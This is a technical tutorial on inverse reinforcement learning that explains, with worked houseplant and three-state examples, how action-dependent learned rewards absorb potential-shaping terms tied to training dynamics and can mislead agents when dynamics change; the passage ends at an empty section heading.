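# How action-dependent rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning absorb the training dynamics and mislead agents when the dynamics change

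## Background: rewards, dynamics and inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward that an expert, such as a driver, a foraging animal or another computer program, is pursuing from how the expert behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, which is a numerical score for what happens at each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Engineers often want to reuse the inferred reward in surroundings different from those where they watched the expert. But a reward that scores actions can fit the expert's behaviour perfectly and still include facts about the old surroundings, so an agent that maximises it elsewhere may do the wrong thing. The explanation uses the standard model of sequential decisions and a 1999 theorem about which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour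 unchanged.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the dynamics T, which give the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function r scores each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

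In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a houseplant is either healthy or dry each morning, and its owner either waters it or leaves it alone. A healthy plant gives the owner a reward of 3 a day, a dry plant gives 0, and the effort of watering subtracts 1. Watering always makes the plant healthy by the next morning. Without water, a healthy plant dries out with probability ½ and a dry plant stays dry. The discount factor is 0.9.

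The value function V*(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s under the best possible policy. Its companion Q*(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent must take action a first and can act optimally afterwards:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE_T[V*(s')], with V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) over the actions.

The advantage function is A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s). It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an MDP can have several optimal policies but only one V*, one Q* and one A*.

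If the owner waters every day, a healthy plant yields a reward of 3 − 1 = 2 a day for ever, a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If the plant starts dry, the first watering gives a reward of −1 and makes the plant healthy the next day, so the total is −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. Skipping a single day with a healthy plant gives 3 + 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 17) = 19.65, slightly less than 20. Skipping a single day with a dry plant gives 0.9 × 17 = 15.3, less than 17. Daily watering is therefore optimal, because skipping a day lowers the total in either state.

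| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Water | 2 | Healthy | 20 | 0 |
| Healthy | Leave | 3 | Healthy or dry, ½ each | 19.65 | −0.35 |
| Dry | Water | −1 | Healthy | 17 | 0 |
| Dry | Leave | 0 | Dry | 15.3 | −1.7 |

### Strictly optimal and soft-optimal experts

To infer a reward from someone's behaviour, an observer must assume something about how the reward produces the behaviour. The oldest assumption is that the expert is strictly optimal. A strictly optimal plant owner waters every day, so the observer learns which action is best in each state but not how much better it is than the alternatives. Forgetting to water a healthy plant could be worse than watering it by 0.35 or by 35, and the owner would behave the same way. Strict optimality also fits people badly, since a single forgotten day contradicts it.

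Most current work therefore assumes a softer expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the purpose of the bonus: it lets an algorithm treat an expert's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model. The bonus at each step is λ times the entropy of the policy in that state, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices and λ sets how much the evenness counts. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the solution. With soft versions of the two value functions,

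Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE_T[V_soft(s')] and V_soft(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q_soft(s,a)/λ),

the entropy-regularised, or soft-optimal, policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))/λ).

Every action has some probability, and worse actions have less. As λ shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches strict optimality.

Solving these equations for the plant with λ = 1 gives V_soft of about 24.7 for a healthy plant and 21.4 for a dry one. These values are higher than before because the totals now include the bonus. The soft-optimal owner leaves a healthy plant unwatered on about 38% of days and a dry plant on about 12%. Mistakes are more common where they lose less reward. This makes the soft expert informative, because the ratio of two action frequencies in a state reveals the gap between the actions' soft Q-values.

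The closely related Boltzmann-rational policy puts the ordinary A* into the exponential and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For the plant it gives 41% and 15%. These numbers differ from the soft-optimal ones because A* is calculated as if the expert will act perfectly from tomorrow onwards, whereas the soft values include the expert's later randomness and the bonus for it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats both policies, along with strict optimality, as the common models of an expert. Work on what behaviour can reveal about a reward usually uses the soft-optimal model.

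### Why infer a reward instead of copying the policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Cao and colleagues trace the problem back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from its optimal policy.

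One reason to infer a reward from behaviour is that people often cannot write it down. Gleave and Toyer mention walking and driving, which humans do easily but would struggle to express as a formula. That alone would not justify IRL, because an engineer with demonstrations can skip the reward and train a program to imitate the actions directly, a method known as behavioural cloning. This is usually simpler, since recovering the reward often makes the solution more complex, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). IRL becomes worth the added complexity when the environment may change.

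Suppose the soil dries more slowly in winter, so that a healthy plant left alone stays healthy with probability 0.9 instead of ½. Someone who copied the summer policy keeps watering every day and still gets a value of 20 from a healthy plant. The owner's reward hasn't changed, so someone who knows it can plan again with the winter dynamics, T'. The best plan is now to leave a healthy plant alone and water a dry one. Its values satisfy V(healthy) = 3 + 0.9 × (0.9 V(healthy) + 0.1 V(dry)) and V(dry) = −1 + 0.9 V(healthy), so V(healthy) = 2.91/0.109, or about 26.7.

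Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a rule for where a four-legged robot put its feet on one slope is of little use on the next, but a reward for stable footholds lets the robot choose its steps on either. Lazzati and Metelli point to demonstrations that engineers collect in a simulator for use on a real machine, where transferring the policy alone can fail. Cao and colleagues, whose aim is prediction, cite the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules shift when the conditions around them change, so forecasts built on the old rules fail.

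In the newest statement of the case, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write more guardedly that a cloned policy is tied to its training dynamics, while a reward can "in principle" transfer. The qualification matters because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Even a constant reward can explain a strictly optimal expert's behaviour, since it makes every action optimal. Whether an inferred reward transfers depends on how it differs from the expert's own, and some differences are harmless under any dynamics.

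### Potential shaping

The best-known family of harmless differences came out of attempts to speed up learning. When an agent receives its reward only at the end of a long task, designers often add extra rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

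In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards that guide an agent without giving it a reason to go in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on their paper of the same name, uses the example of a row of states that leads to a goal. Each move earns −1, and the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. One step forward and one step back then earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1, so the agent gains by going back and forth forever. The solution is to give each state a number, its potential Φ(s), and add the change in potential to the reward for each move. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a step forward still earns the extra 3, but a step back loses 3, so the round trip earns −2, as it did before shaping.

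In general, potential shaping replaces r(s,a,s') by

r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where Φ can be any function of the state. The theorem states that the new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one. To see why, add up the extra terms along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The two cancel, as do +γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line, like the sections of a folding telescope. After N steps only the ends are left:

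γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first part goes to zero as N grows. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that in tasks that end, the term left over at the final step must not depend on the agent's actions, and that the usual way to ensure this is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state.

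Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy at each state s by Φ(s). Q* and V* both fall by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage A*, is unchanged. For a soft-optimal expert, the entropy bonus depends only on the policy, so Q_soft and V_soft also fall by Φ(s) and the shift cancels inside the exponential, so neither kind of expert changes its behaviour.

The argument doesn't depend on T. It holds for each path, however likely that path is, so the same shaped reward preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. In the plant example, if the healthy state has a potential of 10 and the dry state 0, shaping adds −1 when a healthy plant stays healthy, −10 when it dries out, +9 when a dry plant recovers and 0 when it stays dry. In summer, watering a healthy plant is now worth 2 − 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and leaving it is worth ½ × (3 − 1 + 0.9 × 10) + ½ × (3 − 10 + 0.9 × 17) = 9.65. The gap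 is still 0.35. In winter, the same shaped reward makes watering a healthy plant worse than leaving it by 0.67, the same gap as without shaping. An owner who plans with the shaped reward therefore still waters daily in summer and leaves a healthy plant unwatered in winter.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, potential shaping is the only addition that is safe for all dynamics and all original rewards. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed that this holds even when the designer knows that certain transitions cannot happen and requires safety only under dynamics that exclude them. Their result assumes that wherever two next states are possible, different actions can lead to them.

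### Three forms of reward

Rewards come in three forms. A state-only reward r(s) depends only on the current state, like the reward of 3 a day for a healthy plant. A reward r(s,a) can also depend on the action, so it can subtract something for the effort of watering. A next-state reward r(s,a,s') can depend on the outcome as well, so it could reward the owner for each morning on which a dry plant has recovered. Potential shaping needs this third form because γΦ(s') depends on the next state.

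Many IRL methods nevertheless learn a reward of the form r(s,a). Cao and colleagues observe that, within a single MDP, replacing a next-state reward with its average over the possible next states, r(s,a) = E_T[r(s,a,s')], leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. But the average depends on the transition probabilities T, so averaging a shaping term makes the learned reward depend on the dynamics of that one environment.

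## How a state-action reward absorbs a potential, and what remains when the dynamics change

### Averaging over the next state

A reward of the form r(s,a) cannot include the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) itself, but it can include the term's average. Under the training dynamics T, this expected shaping is

γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

This is the absorbed term, and it depends only on s and a. Adding it to the expert's reward r gives the learned reward

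r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

As long as the dynamics remain T, optimizing r̂ works as well as optimizing r. Averaging over the next state doesn't change expected returns, so r̂ has the same effect as ordinary shaping.

In the plant example, suppose again that the healthy state has a potential of 10 and the dry state 0. Watering a healthy plant in summer always keeps it healthy, so the absorbed term is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 and the reward falls from 2 to 1. A healthy plant left alone has an average potential of 5 the next morning, so the absorbed term is 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5 and the reward falls from 3 to −2.5. For watering a dry plant, the absorbed term is 9 and the reward rises from −1 to 8. The reward for leaving a dry plant alone stays at 0. The value of daily watering is then 10 from the healthy state and 17 from the dry state, and skipping one day with a healthy plant still lowers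 the value by 0.35.

The −2.5 combines how much the owner likes a healthy plant with how fast soil dries in summer, and nobody could separate the two from the number alone. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) describe the problem for deterministic dynamics, where each action leads to a single next state T(s,a) and the absorbed term is γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s). They call a learned reward "disentangled" with respect to a set of dynamics if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in the set.

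### Why demonstrations cannot rule the term out

An observer who watches a soft-optimal expert for long enough learns the policy π(a|s) exactly. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues describes every reward that fits it. For any policy that gives each action a positive probability, and for any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π the soft-optimal policy and v its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE_T[v(s')].

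To check this, guess that V_soft = v and put the reward into the definition of Q_soft. The two terms in E_T[v(s')] cancel, which leaves Q_soft(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Then

V_soft(s) = λ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to one. The guess is therefore consistent, and the soft-optimal policy exp((Q_soft − V_soft)/λ) is π. Cao and colleagues complete the proof by showing that no other value function satisfies the equations. If one did, its largest excess over v could not be more than γ times itself, and likewise for its largest shortfall, so both must be zero.

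Conversely, rearranging the formula for the policy shows that any reward that produces π has this form, where v is the reward's soft value function. If two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same behaviour and have value functions v₁ and v₂, then r₂ − r₁ is the absorbed term with potential Φ = v₁ − v₂. A soft-optimal expert's behaviour therefore determines a reward of the form r(s,a) up to an absorbed term.

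Cao and colleagues also count the degrees of freedom that the policy leaves in the reward. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each state, and more data from the same environment doesn't remove them.

The plant has two states and two actions, so the reward has four values, and two of its four degrees of freedom stay open. Here are four choices of v, with λ = 1. Under each of the resulting rewards, a soft-optimal owner in summer leaves the plant unwatered on 38% of the days when it is healthy and 12% of the days when it is dry.

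| Reward | v (healthy, dry) | Water healthy | Leave healthy | Water dry | Leave dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own | 24.7, 21.4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| With potentials of 10 and 0 absorbed | 14.7, 21.4 | 1 | −2.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Leaving always earns 0 | 19.3, 21.4 | 1.45 | 0 | 3.91 | 0 |
| log π | 0, 0 | −0.47 | −0.98 | −0.13 | −2.14 |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to continuous states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They consider a function h(s,a) that someone adds to the reward, and ask when the soft-optimal policy stays the same. It does so exactly when, at each time t,

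h_t(s,a) = ψ_t(s) − E_T[ψ_{t+1}(s')]

for some functions ψ that may vary over time and are zero after the last step. This is the absorbed term again, with γ = 1 and Φ = −ψ. They also give a test that does not mention potentials. Treat h as a reward in its own right, without the entropy bonus, and let the expert carry on as before. If no action the expert takes has any advantage over the expert's average in any state it visits, the demonstrations are the same with h as without it.

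This test also allows the reward to change arbitrarily at states and actions that the expert reaches with probability zero. This ambiguity is separate from absorption. Demonstrations contain no information about a room that nobody could enter, so if the new dynamics make the room reachable, the learned reward there may be anything. In the plant example, the owner visits both states and takes both actions, so absorption is the only source of ambiguity.

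Many methods build the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to a goal, and choose the weights that best explain the demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the directions in which the weights can move without changing the demonstrations depend on the features and the dynamics but not on the expert's own weights, so they are the same for every expert in a given environment. The fitting loss has no curvature along these directions, and Villin and colleagues point out that no number of demonstrations in that environment can determine the reward when such directions exist. A well-chosen small set of features may leave no such direction, but a reward that can take any value at each state and action always has n of them.

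A strictly optimal expert reveals less still. From a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, the rewards that fit a strictly optimal expert who sometimes takes every optimal action are those of the form

r̂(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γE_T[Ψ(s')] − p(s,a),

where Ψ is any function of the state and p is zero for optimal actions and positive for all others. The learner can therefore absorb any potential and also choose the size of every penalty.

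### What selects the potential

Every potential fits the demonstrations equally well, so another part of the method has to choose one. Occasionally researchers choose it explicitly. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn a reward in one environment and plan with it in another. Before transferring the reward, they fix an anchor policy μ and an anchor function g, and require that the average reward in each state s under μ equals g(s). This gives n equations for the n free numbers, so exactly one reward remains.

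The third row of the plant table follows from an anchor like this, the rule that leaving the plant alone earns 0 in either state. The owner gets 3 from leaving a healthy plant alone, so the learned reward must absorb a potential that cancels the 3, even though the rule sounds like a harmless baseline. With Φ(dry) = 0, the healthy state's potential must satisfy 0.9 × ½ × Φ − Φ = −3, which gives Φ(healthy) = 3/0.55, or about 5.45.

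Hao and colleagues note that once the anchor is set, transfer becomes an ordinary statistical problem of estimating and using the chosen reward. They derive error bounds for this problem and test their estimators in a simulator of sepsis treatment. The bounds apply to the anchored reward, so more data brings the learner closer to that reward even if the expert's preferences don't satisfy the anchor.

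More often the choice is a side effect of the algorithm. Many maximum-entropy methods assume that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. Cao and colleagues observe that this amounts to assuming that v is constant, as if the expert never looked beyond the current step. With v = 0, Theorem 1 gives r̂ = λ log π, the last row of the table. In neural networks, weight decay, which penalises large parameters, can determine the choice instead.

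When transitions are random, a finite set of demonstrations contains slightly more of some outcomes than T predicts. A common form of the fitting loss then slopes gently along directions where it should be flat, so minimising it shifts the potential to fit sampling noise. Villin and colleagues remove this drift by projecting the loss onto the directions that demonstrations can determine, but the projection cannot recover the expert's own potential.

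### The leftover term

Suppose now that the learned reward r̂ goes to an agent in an environment with dynamics T'. Adding and subtracting γE_T'[Φ(s')] splits it into three parts:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + {γE_T'[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)} + γ(E_T − E_T')[Φ(s')].

The part in braces is the expected shaping under the new dynamics, so it cannot change the agent's behaviour there. The last part is the leftover term,

Δ(s,a) = γ(E_T − E_T')[Φ(s')].

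An agent that plans with r̂ under T' therefore behaves exactly like one that plans with r + Δ.

Δ is the discounted potential an action used to lead to, minus the discounted potential it leads to now, so the agent still gets credit for where the action used to lead. If a corridor once led to a high-potential state and now leads to a wall, the agent still receives credit for entering the corridor. If an action used to be risky and has become safe, the agent still receives a penalty for the risk.

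The plant owner has the second problem in winter, when a healthy plant left alone stays healthy with probability 0.9 instead of ½. Only leaving a healthy plant has a leftover term, which is

Δ = 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.9) × (Φ(healthy) − Φ(dry)) = −0.36 × (Φ(healthy) − Φ(dry)).

With potentials of 10 and 0, this is −3.6. The learned reward still includes a penalty for summer's risk of drying out, although most of that risk is gone in winter. Starting from a healthy plant, a strictly optimal owner who plans with r̂ values watering daily at 10 and skipping a day at −2.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 17) = 7.13. So the owner keeps watering every day and, by the true reward, gets 20 from a healthy plant instead of the 26.7 from the best winter plan.

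For a soft-optimal owner, the effect is gradual. The four rewards in the earlier table produced identical behaviour in summer, but in winter they produce the following behaviour.

| Reward | Φ(healthy) − Φ(dry) | Δ for leaving a healthy plant | Winter days on which the owner leaves a healthy plant unwatered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| log π | 3.35 | −1.20 | 38% |
| Leaving always earns 0 | 5.45 | −1.96 | 22% |
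| With potentials of 10 and 0 absorbed | 10 | −3.6 | 5% |

Someone who copied the summer policy would leave a healthy plant unwatered on 38% of days. Two of the learned rewards do worse, because they make the owner water more often in winter than in summer, although the plant needs less water in winter.

A change in the discount factor has a similar effect. If the new agent uses γ' instead of γ while the dynamics stay the same, the leftover term is (γ − γ')E_T[Φ(s')].

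Changing to next-state rewards r(s,a,s') is not enough to solve the problem. Such a reward can represent genuine shaping, but it also lets a learner raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing the average. In summer, a bonus of 100 when an unwatered healthy plant stays healthy and a penalty of 100 when it dries out cancel exactly. In winter they average +80. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever T and T' differ, a next-state reward can fit the training environment perfectly and have any average at all in the new one. With a reward of the form r(s,a), the error must at least have the form of Δ for some potential, so we can say when it does harm and how much.

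### When the leftover term does no harm

Fu and colleagues write that if an action leads to a different next state under the new dynamics T', the learned reward is no longer a shaped version of the true one. This is usually the case, but there are exceptions.

The simplest exception is a change that moves probability only between states with equal potential. If a step used to take a robot to one corner of a room and now takes it to another, and Φ is the same in both corners, then E_T[Φ(s')] = E_T'[Φ(s')], so Δ is zero.

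Δ can also be nonzero and still be harmless, if it is itself expected shaping under T'. This means that some function Ψ satisfies

Δ(s,a) = γE_T'[Ψ(s')] − Ψ(s) for every state and action.

The learned reward is then the true reward shaped by Φ + Ψ. For example, suppose the dynamics change only in the agent's start state, the agent never returns there, and Δ is the same for every action in that state. Δ then adds the same one-off bonus to every policy's return, so the differences between policies' returns do not change.

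This rarely happens, because the condition gives one equation for each combination of state and action, while the only unknowns are the two potentials, with one number each per state. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the equations have no solution in which both potentials vary from state to state. For such a pair, a learner can absorb only a constant potential without affecting a soft-optimal agent. The plant in summer and winter is an example, because the equations force Φ(healthy) = Φ(dry). The same property lets an observer who sees the expert in both environments recover the reward up to a constant. Villin and colleagues state the condition for transfer geometrically, requiring enough overlap between what one environment can reveal about the reward and what matters in the other.

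Finally, Δ may be too small to matter. A strictly optimal agent changes its behaviour only if Δ outweighs the true difference between two actions. If no entry of Δ exceeds ε in absolute value, adding Δ moves each Q* by at most ε/(1 − γ), because it changes the reward by at most ε at each step. The best action in every state therefore stays best if 2ε/(1 − γ) is smaller than the narrowest gap between a best action and the runner-up under T'. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the plant in winter, the narrowest gap is 0.67, so the condition guarantees correct behaviour only for ε below about 0.034, but the owner behaves correctly until the penalty for leaving a healthy plant reaches 0.73, more than twenty times as large. A soft-optimal agent has no such threshold, because even a tiny change in Q_soft shifts its action probabilities slightly.

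### How large the loss can be

The size of Δ depends on how much the dynamics have changed and how much the potential varies. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the smallest amount of probability that must be moved between outcomes to turn one into the other. For a healthy plant left alone, turning summer's (½, ½) into winter's (0.9, 0.1) requires moving 0.4 from dry to healthy, so the distance is 0.4.

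Moving a unit of probability from one state to another changes the average potential by at most the range of Φ, the difference between its largest and smallest values. Therefore

|Δ(s,a)| ≤ γ × (total variation distance between T and T' at s, a) × (range of Φ).

For the plant with potentials of 10 and 0, the bound is 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6, which equals the size of Δ. With only two states, any probability that shifts must move between the highest and the lowest potential, so the bound holds with equality.

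To turn this into a bound on the agent's loss, let ε be the largest |Δ(s,a)|. Let π' be the best policy for the true reward under T', and π̂ the policy that the agent chooses because it is best for r + Δ. For any fixed policy, adding Δ changes the value by at most ε/(1 − γ). So, at any starting state,

value of π' under r ≤ value of π' under r + Δ, plus ε/(1 − γ)
≤ value of π̂ under r + Δ, plus ε/(1 − γ)
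≤ value of π̂ under r, plus 2ε/(1 − γ).

The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy for r + Δ. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The argument also works for a soft-optimal agent if its value includes the entropy bonus, because Δ does not affect the bonus that a given policy earns.

For the plant, the bound is 2 × 3.6/0.1 = 72, while the actual loss is 6.7. Adding a constant to Δ does not change the loss, so we can replace 2ε with the difference between the largest and smallest values of Δ, which halves the bound to 36. The rest of the gap comes from assuming the worst case at every step forever.

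The bound is useful mainly for small changes in the dynamics. Value functions are a natural candidate for the absorbed potential, and if rewards span a range of width R, a value function can span up to R/(1 − γ). The bound is then 2γ × distance × R/(1 − γ)². But no policy can lose more than R/(1 − γ), so the bound improves on this limit only if the distance is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.056 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99. The bound therefore guarantees little for an agent that plans far ahead unless the two environments are nearly identical.

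### The extreme case: a reward that records the policy

Suppose that the learner absorbs the expert's entire value function, so that Φ = V*. The learned reward is then

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE_T[V*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a),

the advantage function. With this reward, the old policy is optimal under any dynamics at all. No value of A* is above zero, so no policy can collect a positive total, wherever its actions lead. The old policy takes an action with A* = 0 in every state, so it collects exactly zero, again wherever its actions lead. Nothing can beat it. If the best action in each state was unique under T, the old policy is also the only optimal policy, because any other choice costs something at once and nothing later can make up for it.

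The proof does not use the new dynamics T', so a plant owner with this reward waters daily even in winter, in a rainforest, or in a world where watering kills plants.

The soft-optimal case works in the same way, with λ log π as the reward. In a given state, suppose that an agent uses some other policy q. Its expected reward plus its entropy bonus for that step is

Σₐ q(a|s)(λ log π(a|s) − λ log q(a|s)).

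This is −λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from π, which measures how much q differs from π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so each step contributes at most zero, and only the old policy achieves this. The soft value function is therefore zero everywhere, which is consistent with the formulas. If V_soft is zero, then Q_soft = λ log π(a|s) for any T', so V_soft = λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = λ log 1 = 0, and the soft-optimal policy is π.

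Both proofs assume that the new agent plans the same way as the expert, with the same λ in the soft case. An agent with a different λ also has a leftover term but does not necessarily reproduce the old policy exactly.

Learning such a reward has no advantage over copying the expert's actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, who call λ log π a "myopic" reward, prove that running a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards λ log p, for any set of candidate policies p, is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which chooses the p under which the demonstrations are most probable. The equivalence holds for any finite set of demonstrations as well as in the limit of infinitely many.

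Learners can reach this extreme in several ways. The simplest version of the adversarial algorithm proposed by Fu and colleagues converges to the advantage, which they call "heavily *entangled*" because it scores each action by what the optimal policy did in the training environment. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers algorithms that infer a reward from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. These algorithms usually assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. If people instead prefer the stretch that is closer to optimal behaviour, the algorithm learns the optimal advantage, A*, and treats it as a reward. The paper examines why the usual assumption still tends to work well in practice. If the environment doesn't change, treating A* as a reward does little harm, because A* has the same optimal policies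 as the true reward.

A result from research on reusing old solutions explains why absorbing the value function stops an agent from adapting. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has solved a task under one set of dynamics and then faces another, for instance because the floor of a maze has become more slippery. They show that the agent can find its new policy by starting from the old one and solving a correction problem, in which the reward is

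γE_T'[V_soft(s')] − γE_T[V_soft(s')]

and departures from the old policy carry a cost. This correction reward is −Δ for Φ = V_soft. It contains all the agent's reasons to change its behaviour. A learned reward that has absorbed V_soft supplies +Δ, the two cancel, and the agent stays where it was.

Adamczyk and colleagues prove the cancellation directly by showing that r + Δ has the same optimal values and the same policy under T' as r has under T. They present this as an advantage, because an engineer who solves one task in a safe environment also obtains solutions to other tasks in a more dangerous one. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning because r + Δ seldom describes the task that anyone wanted solved.

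The plant example illustrates the cancellation in the strictly optimal case. In summer, leaving a healthy plant alone for one day is 0.35 worse than watering every day. Winter's lower risk of drying out adds 0.9 × 0.4 × (20 − 17) = 1.08 to the value of leaving it alone, making that choice 0.73 better than watering. If the learned reward has absorbed all of V*, it has a leftover term of −1.08 in winter, which cancels the added value and makes leaving the plant alone 0.35 worse again. Absorbing only part of V* cancels the same fraction of the added value. The owner therefore adapts to winter if the learned reward contains less than about 68% of V* (0.73 / 1.08), and keeps watering every day if it contains more.

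## Three states and two swapped actions

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has only three states. An agent starts in state S, where action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. A and B each have one action, which returns the agent to S. Leaving A earns +1, leaving B earns −1, and both actions at S earn 0. The best policy is to always choose a at S, which earns +1 per round trip.

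Suppose a learner absorbs the potential Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1. Fu and colleagues set γ = 1, so the absorbed term is the next state's potential minus the current state's. Choosing a then earns 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and leaving A earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Choosing b earns −1, and leaving B earns 0. Each nonzero reward now comes one step earlier, when the agent chooses a or b instead of when it leaves A or B.

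| State | Action | Leads to, in training | Leads to, after the swap | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | a | A | B | 0 | +1 |
| S | b | B | A | 0 | −1 |
| A | return | S | S | +1 | 0 |
| B | return | S | S | −1 | 0 |

In training, a round trip through A earns +1 in total and one through B earns −1 under either reward, so both rewards give the same best policy. Then the two actions at S swap destinations. With the true reward, an agent that replans switches to b. With the learned reward, a still earns +1 at S and the return trip earns 0, so the agent keeps choosing a. Each round trip now takes it through B, for a true reward of −1.

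The learned reward in the table above is the advantage function with 1 added to both actions at S. In training, choosing b once instead of a lowers the total reward by 2, so the advantage is 0 for a, −2 for b and 0 for both returns to S. The added 1 doesn't change how policies compare, because the agent is at S on every second step whatever it does. The learned reward has therefore absorbed the training dynamics completely, though a real learner might absorb less.

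### How much absorption changes the choice

To see how much it takes, multiply the potential by c, the share absorbed, and let γ be less than 1. Choosing a now earns γc and choosing b earns −γc, while leaving A earns 1 − c and leaving B earns −(1 − c). After the swap, a round trip that starts with a passes through B and earns

γc − γ(1 − c) = γ(2c − 1).

A round trip that starts with b passes through A and earns

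−γc + γ(1 − c) = γ(1 − 2c).

The agent chooses a, wrongly, as soon as c exceeds ½.

The leftover term gives the same answer. Action a used to lead to a state with potential c and now leads to one with potential −c, so Δ(S,a) = γ(c − (−c)) = 2γc. For b the signs are reversed, so Δ(S,b) = −2γc. The actions that return to S have no leftover term because they still lead there. Under the true reward, a round trip is now worth −γ through a and +γ through b. Adding Δ gives γ(2c − 1) and γ(1 − 2c).

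The two calculations agree exactly because the remaining shaping adds up to zero on every round trip. Bahrpeyma cautions against the common claim that this is true of every cycle. With discounting, a round trip from S adds γ²Φ(S) − Φ(S), which is zero here only because Φ(S) = 0. If Φ(S) were 5 and γ were 0.9, shaping would subtract 0.95 from every round trip, whether through A or B, so the choice between them would not change.

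The threshold is ½ because the swap is symmetric. Action a is better than b by 2γ in training and worse by 2γ afterwards, so its true advantage shifts by 4γ. The optimal values of A and B differ by 2, as do the potentials at c = 1, so c is the share of that difference that the learned reward contains. The learned reward therefore cancels a share c of the shift, and the agent switches to b only if 4γ(1 − c) is greater than 2γ, which means c is less than ½. For the plant, the threshold was 68% because winter's shift was not symmetric.

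With γ = 0.9, always choosing b after the swap has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74 from S, and always choosing a has a value of −4.74. A strictly optimal agent therefore loses nothing when c is below ½ and loses 9.47 when c is above ½, however far above.

### What an ordinary fit selects

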